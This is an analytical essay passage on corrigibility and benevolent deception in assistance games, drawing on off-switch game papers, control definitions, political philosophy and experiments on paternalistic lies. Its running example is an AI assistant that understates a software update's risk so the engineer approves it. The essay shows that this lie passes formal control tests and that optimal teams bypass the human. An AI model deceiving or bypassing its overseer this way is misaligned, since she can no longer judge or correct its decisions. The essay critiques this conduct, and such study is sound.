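A shared reward can favour taking a decision away from someone even when she makes no mistakes and nobody lies. In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything the assistant knows, so a rational human can safely make the final decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption, so the human and the assistant each see part of the situation. The assistant can still act at once, switch itself off or wait for her decision.

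In one of their examples, she wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. Not running the code earns 0. Running it earns the following:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
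| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. If she has version 1.0, the code is worth −1 on average, so she stops it. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. The team can expect

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = 1.$$

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code earns 3 or −1, an average of 1. When the assistant waits, she can work out that the code is modern, so she stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The team can expect

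$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot 1+\frac{1}{2}\cdot 2.5 = \frac{7}{4}.$$

No other pair of policies earns as much, so the best team bypasses a fully rational human half the time. In some of those cases she has version 2.0 and would have stopped the legacy code if she had known about it.

Full communication removes the need for this. If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can make every decision, and the team averages 2. But the team also averages 2 if she tells the assistant which version she has and it makes every decision, so the payoff can be the same whether she decides everything or nothing.

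Smaller improvements in the human's information can backfire. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if she can see only the first digit of her version number. If she can see the whole number, the best payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but she makes fewer decisions because the assistant now runs one type of code without asking. When it does wait, she can infer that she is dealing with the other type. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the assistant's waiting implies. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may have a reason to keep her less informed.

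### What obedience costs

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied an assistance game in which the human gives imperfect orders. At each step she orders an action, and the robot either follows the order or does something else. Milli and colleagues define the robot's *obedience* as the probability that it follows her order, and its *autonomy advantage* as

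$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{ordered action})\big].$$

The optimal robot uses all of a person's orders so far to estimate what she wants, then does whatever is best on that estimate. She does at least as well with this robot as with one that always obeys, and it always obeys her only if she always gives the best order. A person who gives worse orders eventually gains more from the robot, although it takes longer to learn what she wants. In the long run, it follows her orders only when they are optimal.

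In this model, a robot can't gain any advantage without sometimes disobeying. The engineer's assistant can, because it influences her orders, which Milli and colleagues' robot cannot do. It obeys perfectly, running the update because she told it to, and the team still gains 5 hours compared with having an honest, equally obedient assistant. A perfect record of obedience is therefore weak evidence that the human is in control if the robot also writes the reports her orders depend on.

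In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot that considered irrelevant features of an action still did better than one that always obeyed, but a robot that missed features the human cared about could do worse. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience for now. A wish to base decisions on true information is a feature that a modeller might leave out, and if the engineer has that wish, the lie gains her less than 5 hours.

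### A helpful lie passes the tests

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, break control down into conditions that someone could check. An AI system first does something that may influence the human, such as sending a report. She then either asks it to shut down ($H=0$) or lets it continue, and it either shuts down ($S=0$) or doesn't. $U$ is the value of the result to her, $U_{S=0}$ is what that value would be after a shutdown, and $o$ stands here for everything she observes before deciding. If we treat stopping the update as shutdown, the assistant that reports a 10% risk as 5% meets all three conditions:

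| Condition | Definition | In the update example |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | $P(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$: it always shuts down if she asks | Her button works |
| Vigilance | if $\mathbb{E}[U \mid o] < \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0} \mid o]$, then $H=0$: she asks whenever shutting down is better | Running the update is worth 5 hours, so she has no need to ask |
| Caution | $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$: shutting down does no harm on average | Stopping earns 0 |

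Carey and Everitt call a system *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient, is cautious, and ensures that the human is vigilant. They prove that such a system never leaves the human worse off on average.

Harmful deception violates the vigilance condition. If the assistant reported a 30% risk as 5%, the engineer would run an update that loses 5 hours on average, when she should have stopped it. But benevolent deception violates none of the conditions, because the expected values in the definition of vigilance depend on what the assistant actually does, not on what she believes. As long as the assistant understates only risks below 20%, she counts as vigilant even though she doesn't know what it is doing.

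Carey and Everitt write that a cautious system that ensures vigilance can't use deception to avoid shutdown. This is true of shutdowns the engineer needs, but her assistant uses deception to avoid one she doesn't need. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that other kinds of manipulation can pass their test if enough good comes with them. For example, a system might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

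Carey and Everitt started from a stricter 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, in which a *corrigible* system accepts correction and, among other things, doesn't attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers. They replaced this with a condition on behaviour, partly because behaviour is easier to test than intention. That is a sensible reason, but their condition no longer rules out the engineer's case.

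They also consider what would happen if the human's values and behaviour changed. A system is *non-obstructive* if, for a given set of such changes, letting it continue would be at least as good for her as shutting it down. One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she asks. It still shuts down whenever she needs it to, because it has worked out whether she values the conversation. If she came to care only about whether it obeyed her, its policy would be worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0. They also describe an assistance-game system that behaves well by her present values but would obstruct her if they changed.

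The engineer's assistant fails this test for some changes of mind. Suppose that she comes to regard a failed update as costing her 190 hours instead of 40. Her 5% limit is now exactly right, and running an update with a 10% risk is worth

$$0.9\cdot 10 - 0.1\cdot 190 = -10$$

hours. If the assistant reports "10%", she stops the update. If it hasn't noticed the change and reports "5%", she runs it. Carey and Everitt prove that an obedient system that ensures vigilance is non-obstructive, but only for changes that leave her vigilant, and this one does not. An assistant that followed her values perfectly would stop lying in time. Even so, her change of mind would have an effect only because the assistant noticed it.

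In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, using two cases in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. In the first, acting is always worth −2 and switching off is worth −1. The assistant waits, tells the truth, and acts only because a careless overseer approves everything. It is corrigible, but the result is bad. In the second, acting is always worth a small positive amount and switching off is worth 0. The assistant disables the switch and acts without saying anything, which benefits the human but isn't corrigible.

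These cases are enough for the proof, but they don't show that people often have to give up one for the other. In the second case, a sensible overseer would have approved the action, so waiting would not have reduced the payoff. The file-deletion game is better evidence of a trade-off, because always waiting reduces the team's payoff by 0.75. The false "5%" falls between Nayebi's cases, since the assistant waits for approval and leaves the switch alone but lies. Nayebi's design would rule out the lie by ranking truthfulness above the task.

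### A kind master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person can lack freedom even if nobody ever interferes with her. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates this with Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider still holds the reins, and a kind master who never gives an order is likewise still a master. In Pettit's terms, one party *dominates* another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. He counts interference as arbitrary if the person affected doesn't control it, however good the reasons for it. Someone who acts on their own interpretation of your interests, and discounts yours, is therefore dominating you.

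On this view, the assistant dominates the engineer even when it tells the truth. If its tests show a 2% risk and it reports "2%", it does so because the true figure happens to lead her to the best decision. If no update this year carries a risk between 5% and 20%, an assistant incapable of reporting a false figure would send the same reports and earn the same reward. Pettit would say that only the assistant that can misreport dominates her. A reward based on what happens can't reflect this difference, which lies in what the assistant could have done.

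The shared reward may protect the human, because it prevents the assistant from pursuing anything except what she values. The philosopher Robert Sparrow considers a similar defence of a future AI far more intelligent than people. As Luck reconstructs Sparrow's argument, we should want to be free, and so not to be dominated, but even a friendly superintelligence would dominate us because it could interfere in our choices and we couldn't stop it. Sparrow thinks we would remain free only if the AI *could not* act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a system. He also questions whether something with such limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck replies that most people are agents even though they are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun.

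A common-payoff model assumes that Sparrow's condition is met, because the assistant's only goal is the human's reward. The assistant can't act against the engineer's interests, but it can override her judgement about how to pursue them, and she has no control over when it does. She is therefore still subject to domination in Pettit's sense, and Sparrow's condition is too weak to protect her from a helpful lie.

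In another respect, she is better off than the people Sparrow has in mind. He argues that citizens' ability to overthrow their government is the ultimate check on it, and that they would have no such check on a superintelligence. The engineer could uninstall her assistant at any time, but she has no reason to as long as she believes the lie. *Digital Domination* (2025) raises a similar concern about advertising and social media algorithms. People have little power over these algorithms, which can influence what they think and do without their noticing, so domination of this kind doesn't require a superintelligence.

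Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", by which people are free from domination if they can look one another in the eye as equals. Sparrow uses it to argue against superintelligent AI, whose favour people would have to court. But the test works only for people who understand their situation. The engineer might pass it easily, but only because she doesn't know what the assistant is doing, and so treats it as a tool and feels no need to please it.

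Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this must be bad. Luck says that if Sparrow's argument works, we should also hope that God doesn't exist, since a perfectly good God would have even more power over us. Luck then imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every other civilisation that might threaten it, and argues that an AI that could stop the attack would be better than one that could never act against our interests. Luck concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing may dominate us for the right reasons.

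Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, reply that this approach is highly problematic if we understand how the AI works, and even more so if we don't. But the engineer's complaint doesn't depend on whether they are right. Luck's clearest examples involve preventing an atrocity or stopping a parent from burning a child, whereas the engineer's rule mainly wastes her own time. Luck also thinks we must weigh the benefits of interference against the loss of freedom. So even on Luck's view, domination involves a loss that a reward counting only hours leaves out.

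### An authority she doesn't know about

The best defence of the assistant is Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority. As Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons that already apply to them, even if they don't understand its reasoning. For example, a hiker who can't read the map is still more likely to reach the summit she already had in mind if she follows a guide's instructions.

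The engineer's reasons are the hours she could save or lose. She acts on them better by accepting the assistant's judgement than by applying her own rule. The assistant's authority would extend only to software updates, on which its judgement is better than hers.

However, Rost adds that Raz's account applies only where people can independently assess how well the authority performs. The engineer can't do this for an authority she doesn't know she has. She takes "5%" as evidence for her own decision, while the assistant uses it as an instruction to run the update. If the update succeeds, she will credit her 5% rule.

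A longer record wouldn't necessarily help her. Over a hundred such updates, about ten will fail instead of the five she expects, and the team will gain about 500 hours instead of 750. If she noticed the difference, she would probably conclude that the assistant is bad at testing software, even though it tests software well and chooses acceptable risks better than she does. She can't learn this from the record because she doesn't know which decisions were the assistant's.

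Rost is mainly interested in superintelligent governments, whose performance people might be unable to judge because the gap in ability is too great. He argues that most theories of legitimate authority tacitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. The engineer and her assistant need not differ so much in ability. She could understand a 10% risk, and the only reason she can't judge the assistant's performance is that it hides the figure.

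Rost also discusses *fiduciary* theories, on which authority comes from a duty to act in other people's interests, as a trustee does. Those people needn't have chosen the trustee, but they must be able to end the arrangement. The assistant seems to do well by this standard too, since it acts in the engineer's interests and she can switch it off, but she can't decide whether to end an arrangement she doesn't know about.

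Both theories support an assistant that openly advises her to run the update. She would know whose judgement she was relying on, and she could compare its advice with the results and stop following it. The secret assistant can also get its way when she would have refused the advice, but neither theory supports it in those cases.

### The right to be wrong

Perhaps someone with such a bad rule has no legitimate claim to decide, just as the toddler in the self-driving car has no right to the off switch. If people should control decisions so that things go as they want, it is odd to insist on the human's control when it has the opposite effect.

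The political philosopher David Estlund calls one version of this argument the "expert/boss fallacy". Knowing more than other people doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule them. As Rost points out, Viehoff reaches the same conclusion without doubting the experts' knowledge. This matters for the engineer because we have assumed that the assistant is right about the risk and about her values. Its expertise gives her a good reason to listen to it, but we would need a further argument to show that it may decide for her.

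A right to decide must include some right to make mistakes. If the engineer's right lapsed whenever she was about to make a mistake, whoever determined when that was would have the real power to decide. If that were the assistant, she could choose only what it had already found to be correct. In the update example, letting her make a mistake loses 5 hours.

The right has limits. A toddler can't yet weigh the risks of driving, and an engineer whose mistake would shut down a hospital can't defend it by saying the choice was hers. Estlund and Viehoff are also writing about political authority, whereas the engineer may decide about updates only because her employer gave her the job. The employer could raise her limit to 20%, or hand the decision to the assistant, without violating her rights.

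But these are reasons for taking the decision away from her openly. The employer would tell her that she was no longer responsible for updates, and she could object, or at least stop signing for them. An assistant that refused a dangerous order would also tell her that it had refused. The lie leaves her formally in charge while someone else decides. The claim that she is unfit to decide can't justify that, because if she is unfit, she shouldn't be approving updates at all.

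## What people accept when they are misled for their own good

Philosophers and judges can explain why the lie wrongs the engineer, but people in her position may not feel wronged. If most of them wouldn't mind, a modeller would have some justification for leaving the deception out of the reward. Asking people whether they value honesty won't settle this, because honesty usually brings better results too. An experiment has to separate the deception from the results, and few do this cleanly.

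### A lie that pays both players

*Does telling white lies signal pro-social preferences?* (Biziou-van-Pol, Haenen and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment that was close to a common-payoff game. Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, were each assigned to group 1 or group 2. Each participant then told a second player which group they were in. Telling the truth earned each player 10 cents, and lying earned each player 15. An assistant scored by a shared reward would lie every time. Of the 598 participants, 83% lied and 17% told the truth, which cost each player 5 cents.

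The honest minority doesn't seem to have been careless or mean. Everyone had passed a comprehension test. In a second game, the honest participants gave more money to a stranger or cooperated more often, although the difference in giving was only borderline significant once the researchers controlled for sex, age and education. Some people apparently treat telling the truth as a rule that holds even when everyone would gain from breaking it.

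The 83% figure probably overstates how willing people are to lie for someone else's good. In another version, with 614 participants, the lie raised the listener's pay from 10 cents to 30 but cut the speaker's from 10 cents to 9, and only 23% told it. Both versions also measure only speakers' willingness to lie, since the listener made no decision and nobody asked what the listener thought of the lie.

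### Lies seen from the receiving end

People can think well of someone who lies for another person's benefit. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) describes experiments by Levine and Schweitzer in which a lie earned the listener more money than the truth. Participants judged these liars more ethical than people who told the truth, even when the liar gained as well. They also entrusted more money to the liars than to people who had told a harmful truth, but they had less confidence in the liars' honesty. An engineer who reacted this way to her assistant's lie would still trust its goodwill but would have less confidence in the figures it gave her.

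*Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) found that people responded much less favorably to paternalistic lies, which it defines as lies meant to help someone when the liar has to guess what is good for that person. This definition is narrower than Stokke's, which covers any lie meant to benefit the person who hears it.

Most of their seven experiments used a coin-flip game. A "Sender" saw how the coin landed and reported the result to the participant, who then called heads or tails. A correct call won one prize and a wrong call won another, and only the Sender knew what the prizes were. The coin had landed heads, so a Sender who reported tails was lying to steer the participant towards the other prize. The researchers then revealed everything the Sender had known and asked participants to rate the Sender's moral character from 1 to 7. The researchers also deceived participants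 about the Sender, which was actually a computer.

| Participants | Prizes | Honest Sender | Lying Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 adults in a north-eastern US city | a safer or a riskier gamble | 4.94 | 3.62 |
| (same experiment) | one lottery ticket for the truth, two for the lie | 3.99 | 4.54 |
| 189 people online | a chance of a McDonald's or a Whole Foods gift card | 5.26 | 3.50 |
| 534 people online | a chance of $10 today or $30 in three months | 5.40 | 3.67 |
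| (same experiment) | one lottery ticket for the truth, two for the lie | 4.50 | 4.70 |

In every pair except the tickets, the two prizes were about equally popular in advance, and the researchers varied which prize went with the lie. A Sender who lied to get someone the riskier gamble was therefore guessing at that person's tastes. A Sender who lied to get someone a second ticket didn't have to guess, because almost everyone prefers two tickets to one.

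This explains most of the difference from Levine and Schweitzer's results, because their lies also brought a benefit that nobody would dispute. But approval was weaker here. The lying Sender's advantage in the ticket games was borderline significant in one experiment and not significant in the other.

Participants in the largest of these three experiments also said why they objected. When the Sender had lied based on a guess, they were less likely to believe that the Sender was trying to do what was best for them, and more likely to say that the Sender had violated their autonomy and misjudged what they wanted. But when the lie earned them a second ticket, they did not see it as a greater violation of their autonomy than telling the truth.

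That is hard to reconcile with the view that every helpful lie intrudes on a person's autonomy. People may overlook the intrusion when they like the result, or they may care about it only when the liar could have been wrong.

#### The same prize by a worse route

Another experiment by Lupoli and colleagues gives the best evidence that people mind deception itself, not only its results. The researchers first asked people whether they would prefer $10 now or $30 in three months. Later, 223 of these people played a version of the game in which the Sender's message alone determined the prize they could win. They then rated their satisfaction with the outcome from 1 to 7.

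People who got the $30 option rated it 5.71 after an honest message and 4.73 after a lie. For the $10 option, the ratings were 5.28 and 4.56. Honesty made about the same difference whether or not people received the prize they said they preferred. Losing the choice can't explain the lower ratings after a lie either, because an honest message fixed the prize just as a lie did.

Still, getting the preferred prize raised satisfaction by 1.37 points on average, more than the 0.84 points for an honest message. People who got their preferred prize through a lie were, if anything, slightly more satisfied than those who got the other prize with an honest message.

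These participants all knew about the lie when they gave their ratings, but the engineer never finds out. She will not feel let down or become less satisfied with the five hours she expects to save. Lupoli points out that a well-meant lie sometimes backfires simply because someone discovers it. A hedonist could accept all these results and conclude only that assistants should avoid getting caught.

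But the participants' resentment is also a judgement about what happened before they knew. Someone who discovers that a friend has been reading her diary is angry about the reading, and would probably not accept that it was fine until she found out. The ratings suggest that many people would object to a lie like the engineer's if they knew the facts, but can't show that she is worse off while she doesn't know.

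#### A liar who knows what she wants

When the assistant gives the engineer the false "5%", it knows how much an extra ten hours of work matter to her and how bad a failure would be for her. By her own standards, the lie is more like the second lottery ticket than the riskier gamble. But she hasn't done the calculation, so if she learned about the lie, she might at first think the assistant had gambled with her time. She might forgive it once she saw the calculation.

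Lupoli and colleagues tested something similar with 388 people, who read three short stories and imagined that someone had lied to them. In one, a friend recommends the salad at her favourite restaurant and says it is her favourite dish there. She prefers the double cheeseburger, but the participant is trying to lose weight. The liar's moral rating averaged 4.54 when the stories said that the two had already discussed what the participant wanted, and 3.99 when they had never discussed it.

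So a liar's knowledge seems to make a lie more acceptable. But an assistant that has worked out the engineer's preferences by watching her differs from a friend she has confided in, because she has never told the assistant that she would like to be deceived. *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, a Chicago Booth press release about the research, quotes Levine as saying that people welcome deception when they agree that it leaves them better off, or have already made it known that they want it.

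A shared reward also guarantees that the assistant means well, but good intentions may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment, 206 people read about lies told by a doctor, a financial adviser and an official who concealed a security threat. Some participants read that the liar was sincerely trying to do what was best for them. This raised the liar's moral rating only from 3.53 to 3.76 and had no significant effect on whether participants thought the lie violated their autonomy.

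Stating good intentions did even less to appease people who could punish the liar. In another coin-flip experiment, 528 participants could take money from a bonus of up to $10 that the Sender might win. They took $1.97 on average from a liar and $1.23 from an honest Sender. Some Senders added that they were just trying to get the participant the outcome they thought the participant would want. Participants rated these Senders as more moral than the others but took about as much money from them.

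### When the deceiver is a machine

People might expect either more or less honesty from a robot than from a friend. Chakraborti and Kambhampati studied this by asking 147 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine searching a building for survivors after an earthquake. Of these, 49 had a human teammate, 48 had a robot teammate, and 50 judged how a robot treated its human teammate.

Each group considered three ways to help the team by misleading a teammate. The searcher could falsely report that an area was clear, so the teammate would search somewhere else. The searcher could give a false but simple reason for taking a roundabout route. Or the searcher could secretly block the teammate's path, so the teammate would have to unlock a door the searcher needed to use. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each was fine because it helped the team, then answered again assuming the teammate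 would probably find out.

The false report about the area is closest to the false "5%", because it gives the teammate a wrong belief to change what they do. Opinion was split for and against, with few people in the middle. It made little difference who the teammate was or whether they would find out.

Participants were more tolerant of the false reason for the route, and about 60% of those with a robot teammate approved of it. When the teammate was likely to find out, only the group with a robot teammate still approved. Support for blocking the path also fell when discovery was likely, though participants remained more willing to do this to a robot than to a human. Across all the questions, participants judged a robot that misled a human much as they judged a human who did so.

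Discovery mattered to participants even when the lie helped the team, perhaps because they realised they couldn't defend the lie to the person they had told it to. They may also have worried that the teammate would stop trusting them, a harm we have set aside. We can't use their answers to distinguish between these explanations.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also asked about a true explanation that the searcher had not used when planning the route. Only 15% of people with a human teammate objected to it, and more than half approved. People don't seem to insist on hearing the real reasoning behind a decision as long as what they hear is true. An assistant could therefore show the engineer a simple calculation even if it had reached its recommendation another way.

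These groups were small, and the wording encouraged participants to agree by stating that the lie improved the team's performance. More importantly, no participant imagined being the person misled. Someone who approves of lying to a teammate hasn't consented on the teammate's behalf, and may not even have consented to being told such lies herself.

#### Comforting lies and hidden cameras

The purpose of a lie can matter more than how deceptive people think it is. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) gave 498 people one of three stories about a robot and asked them to rate how much they approved of the robot's behaviour, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100.

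- A robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although he died years ago. Approval averaged +22.7 and deceptiveness 62.4.
- A robot that helps to move a heavy couch tells a co-worker that it will be sore tomorrow, although it can't feel anything. Approval averaged −39.3 and deceptiveness 60.4.
- A cleaning robot in a rented house secretly films a guest. Approval averaged −74.6 and deceptiveness 78.3.

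People thought the first two robots about equally deceptive, but approval of them differed by 62 points. The participants' reasons help explain the difference. In Maria's case, 58% offered a justification such as sparing her feelings or preventing harm, and only ten people said that nothing could justify the lie. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) divides deception into "hiding the truth and showing the false", following a 2025 review by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi. That division doesn't explain the difference, because Maria's robot and the one with the couch both show something false.

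Each kind of deception had only one story, so some of the difference may come from plot details. Maria is also a poor comparison for the engineer. Her illness prevents her from remembering her husband's death, so the truth would hurt her and then she would forget it. The lie comforts her and doesn't affect any important decision. The engineer can understand a 10% risk, and the assistant lies to push her towards a particular decision. People also disagreed widely about Maria's robot, with a standard deviation of 59.4 points, so many disapproved even of this lie.

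#### Help that goes too far

People also object when an assistant takes over openly. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, reports a field study of 305 people and 23 everyday situations in which AI assistants were more or less proactive. Participants broadly accepted soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. They did not always think this reduced their autonomy, so a survey about autonomy alone would miss some of what they disliked.

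The study concerns unrequested help, not lies, but it suggests why the false "5%" might go unnoticed. The assistant leaves the last click to the engineer, so to her it looks like the kind of help that people accept, and she couldn't see that the assistant had gone further unless she knew about the lie.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language-model assistants on 3,000 simulated requests and scored how well they supported the user's agency, meaning her capacity to shape her own future by acting. Some of the simulated users had an odd criterion for a decision, such as a fondness for palindromes, which conflicted with an ordinary benefit such as money. A model scored well if it respected the criterion and badly if it steered the user towards the benefit. The engineer's 5% rule is a less eccentric example of a criterion of this kind.

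The models' support for agency was low to moderate overall. But Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores, for instance because they would rather have a quick answer than a clarifying question. They also argue that simple approval ratings aren't enough to ensure that AI systems benefit people. On that view, the engineer's satisfaction with her assistant would be weak evidence of whether it respects her choices.

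### What people pay to decide for themselves

Economists have tried to measure how much people would pay for control over a decision. This is difficult because people often expect to decide better than anyone else, and those who want control for that reason are paying for a better outcome.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) dealt with this in *The Control Premium* by first asking participants for their expectations. Each participant estimated the chance that she would answer one quiz question correctly and the chance that a partner would answer a different one correctly. She then chose which answer to bet on. Someone who cares only about money should bet on whichever answer she thinks is more likely to be right. If she bets on herself despite rating her partner's chances higher, overconfidence can't explain her choice.

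According to figures published in 2014 and given in the encyclopedia entry *Control premium*, participants' own estimates implied that they should bet on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control. For an update worth an expected 5 hours, that would be 24 to 45 minutes. At that rate, the engineer would gladly spend a quarter of an hour on an explanation, but she wouldn't give up the whole 5 hours for a bare "10%". A quiz is a weak basis, though, for estimating what people would give up in other situations.

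Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, separated control from outcome in another way. They found the point at which a person was just willing to hand a decision to someone else. At that point, she faced one gamble if she kept the decision and another if she gave it up. They then asked her to value the same two gambles with no decision attached. If she valued the gamble that came with giving up the decision more highly, she must have been sacrificing the difference to keep control. *Don't patronize me!*, an experimental paper on people's wish to bring about their own results, cites this study and the quiz experiment as evidence that people hold on to control even at a material loss.

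In all this work, participants knew who would be deciding. The engineer thinks she is already deciding, so she has no reason to give anything up for control. *Don't patronize me!* also cites research by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predict far better than they do unless they could slightly influence the result. A stop button and a figure to compare with her 5% rule might satisfy the engineer in the same way, even though the assistant chose the figure to ensure she wouldn't press the button.

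It also matters why people value control. Ferreira (2024), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, describes experiments in which participants in both France and Japan valued control for its own sake. The researchers tested whether this came from a desire for independence from others, power or self-reliance, and only self-reliance had a significant effect. Pikulina and Tergiman (2020), in *The Role of Non-Interference in Preferences for Autonomy in Pay*, found that most people would not pay to reduce other people's interference in their pay when doing so brought no other advantage.

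These results offer only limited support to the engineer's complaint. Pettit would say the assistant dominates her because it can interfere in her choices, but most of Pikulina and Tergiman's participants wouldn't have paid to prevent interference as such. Self-reliance fits her case better. She believes she is relying on her own judgement, and the lie deprives her of something she cares about if she wants to actually do so, but not if she only wants to feel that she is.

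The minority who did pay to avoid interference gave up a meaningful part of their earnings. 17% of people refused a lie that would have paid everyone, and the searchers in the earthquake story split into two groups. An average of such different attitudes may describe hardly anyone. The engineer might care much more about the true figure than most people do, and their indifference would not remove her grievance. If she didn't mind the lie, other people's resentment would not give her one either.

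## Writing the interest into the reward

If the engineer minds being deceived, a defender of the common-payoff model can include that in theta, which describes what she wants and need not be limited to working software. An engineer who minds has a different theta from one who doesn't, and an assistant that maximises her true reward will take the difference into account. On this view, the lie looked good only because the modeller left out part of her reward.

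### What theta can already express

Let $d$ be the number of hours the engineer would give up to avoid one false report, and let $x$ be the risk that the tests found. The modeller makes $d$ part of theta, stores $x$ in the state, and sets

$$R = \text{hours gained} - d\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{report} \neq x],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the report differs from $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is still an ordinary reward over states and actions.

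Including $x$ in the state lets the modeller distinguish lies from honest mistakes. If the state recorded only whether the update is faulty, the modeller could penalise the assistant only for reporting a low risk when there is a fault. That would penalise an assistant that made an honest mistake because its tests had missed the fault, but not one that lied by reporting a low risk after its tests had wrongly found a fault.

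The penalty also misses deception by true statements. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even when every disclosed fact is true. To penalise that, the modeller has to add the human's estimate of the risk, $b$, to the state. The permission variable described earlier could exempt any understatement she had agreed to.

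The defence works for this engineer because she takes every figure literally. The report therefore determines $b$, and a reward over the enlarged state can include everything she cares about.

It works less well for someone who thinks about how the assistant reports. Take the earlier case where half of all updates have a 5% risk and half have a 10% risk. Today's update has a 5% risk, and the assistant truthfully reports "5%". She believes 5% if she knows that the assistant always tells the truth, but 7.5% if she knows that it also reports "5%" for every 10% update. The update, the tests and the report are the same in both cases, but her belief is accurate only in the first, because it depends on what the assistant would have reported about other updates. That is part of the assistant's policy, which the modeller can't fix in advance because the model is meant to find the best policy.

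### Rewards that depend on beliefs

Economists have a framework for such cases. Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological games and sequential rationality*, introduced *psychological games*, in which a player's payoff depends on what she believes as well as on what happens. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, extended the framework and compared it with games in which players don't know one another's tastes, as in an assistance game. If $z$ is the complete record of how a game went, the payoffs have these forms:

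| Kind of game | Payoff | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | $u(z)$ | what happened |
| with unknown tastes | $v(z, \theta)$ | what happened, and theta |
| psychological | $u(z, \mu)$ | what happened, and the player's beliefs $\mu$ about how others will act and what they believe |

Players can also have beliefs about theta, but theta and those beliefs exist before the game starts. Beliefs about how others will act depend on what the others actually do, so a solution to a psychological game has to determine behaviour and beliefs together.

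A later survey, *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg 2020), gives the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty if she tips less than the driver expects. She has $M$ dollars and tips $t$, and the driver expects $\tau$. Her utility is

$$(M - t) - g\cdot\max(\tau - t,\ 0).$$

If $g$ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects, because the guilt from holding back a dollar outweighs the dollar she keeps. Theta could include $g$, her sensitivity to guilt, but not $\tau$, his belief about what she will do.

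Modeling the engineer's interest requires the extended version of the framework. In the 1989 version, each player's payoff can depend only on that player's own beliefs, and only on those held before the game begins. But the engineer cares about what she believes after reading the report, and the assistant shares a reward that depends on her beliefs. Battigalli and Dufwenberg removed both restrictions. They also let payoffs depend on other players' strategies, including what those players would have done in situations that never arose. The engineer could therefore prefer an assistant that would have told her the truth about a riskier update, even if no such update came up. This is close to Pettit's complaint about a kind master, although Pettit objects to what the master *could* do, whether or not he ever would.

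The framework is hard to use. It involves infinite hierarchies of beliefs and gives little guidance on how to model any particular motive, according to *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games* (Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg, 2019).

A reward that depends on beliefs doesn't necessarily favour honesty. In an example from *Dynamic psychological games*, Gwen is anxious about her health, and her doctor, Hal, has diagnosed a serious illness. The most appropriate treatment would reveal how ill she is. If Hal cares about her anxiety as well as her health, he may have a reason to prescribe something else. To favour honesty, the modeller has to reward accurate beliefs rather than pleasant ones.

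What players learn after the game can matter too, which is never true of an ordinary game. The 2020 survey describes people who choose their clothes partly so that others will think their tastes are conventional. If others will find out their real tastes anyway, they might as well wear what they like. If the engineer minds only how she would feel on discovering the lie, it does her no harm, because we assume she never discovers it. If she wants her belief to be accurate when she decides, the lie still harms her.

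Economists also have a term, *procedural utility*, for the well-being people get from the processes they live under, apart from the results (Frey, Benz and Stutzer, 2003, *Introducing Procedural Utility*). The paper cites a study of people in court-ordered arbitration, who were much more likely to accept the award if they thought the procedure had been fair, whatever the award was. *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005) counts how other people treat us among the sources of procedural utility.

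The defender of theta would say that fair treatment is just another outcome that people value. Frey and colleagues accept that anyone can define "outcome" that broadly, but reply that economists usually mean something narrower, such as income. Common-payoff models are usually narrow too, rewarding only the completed task.

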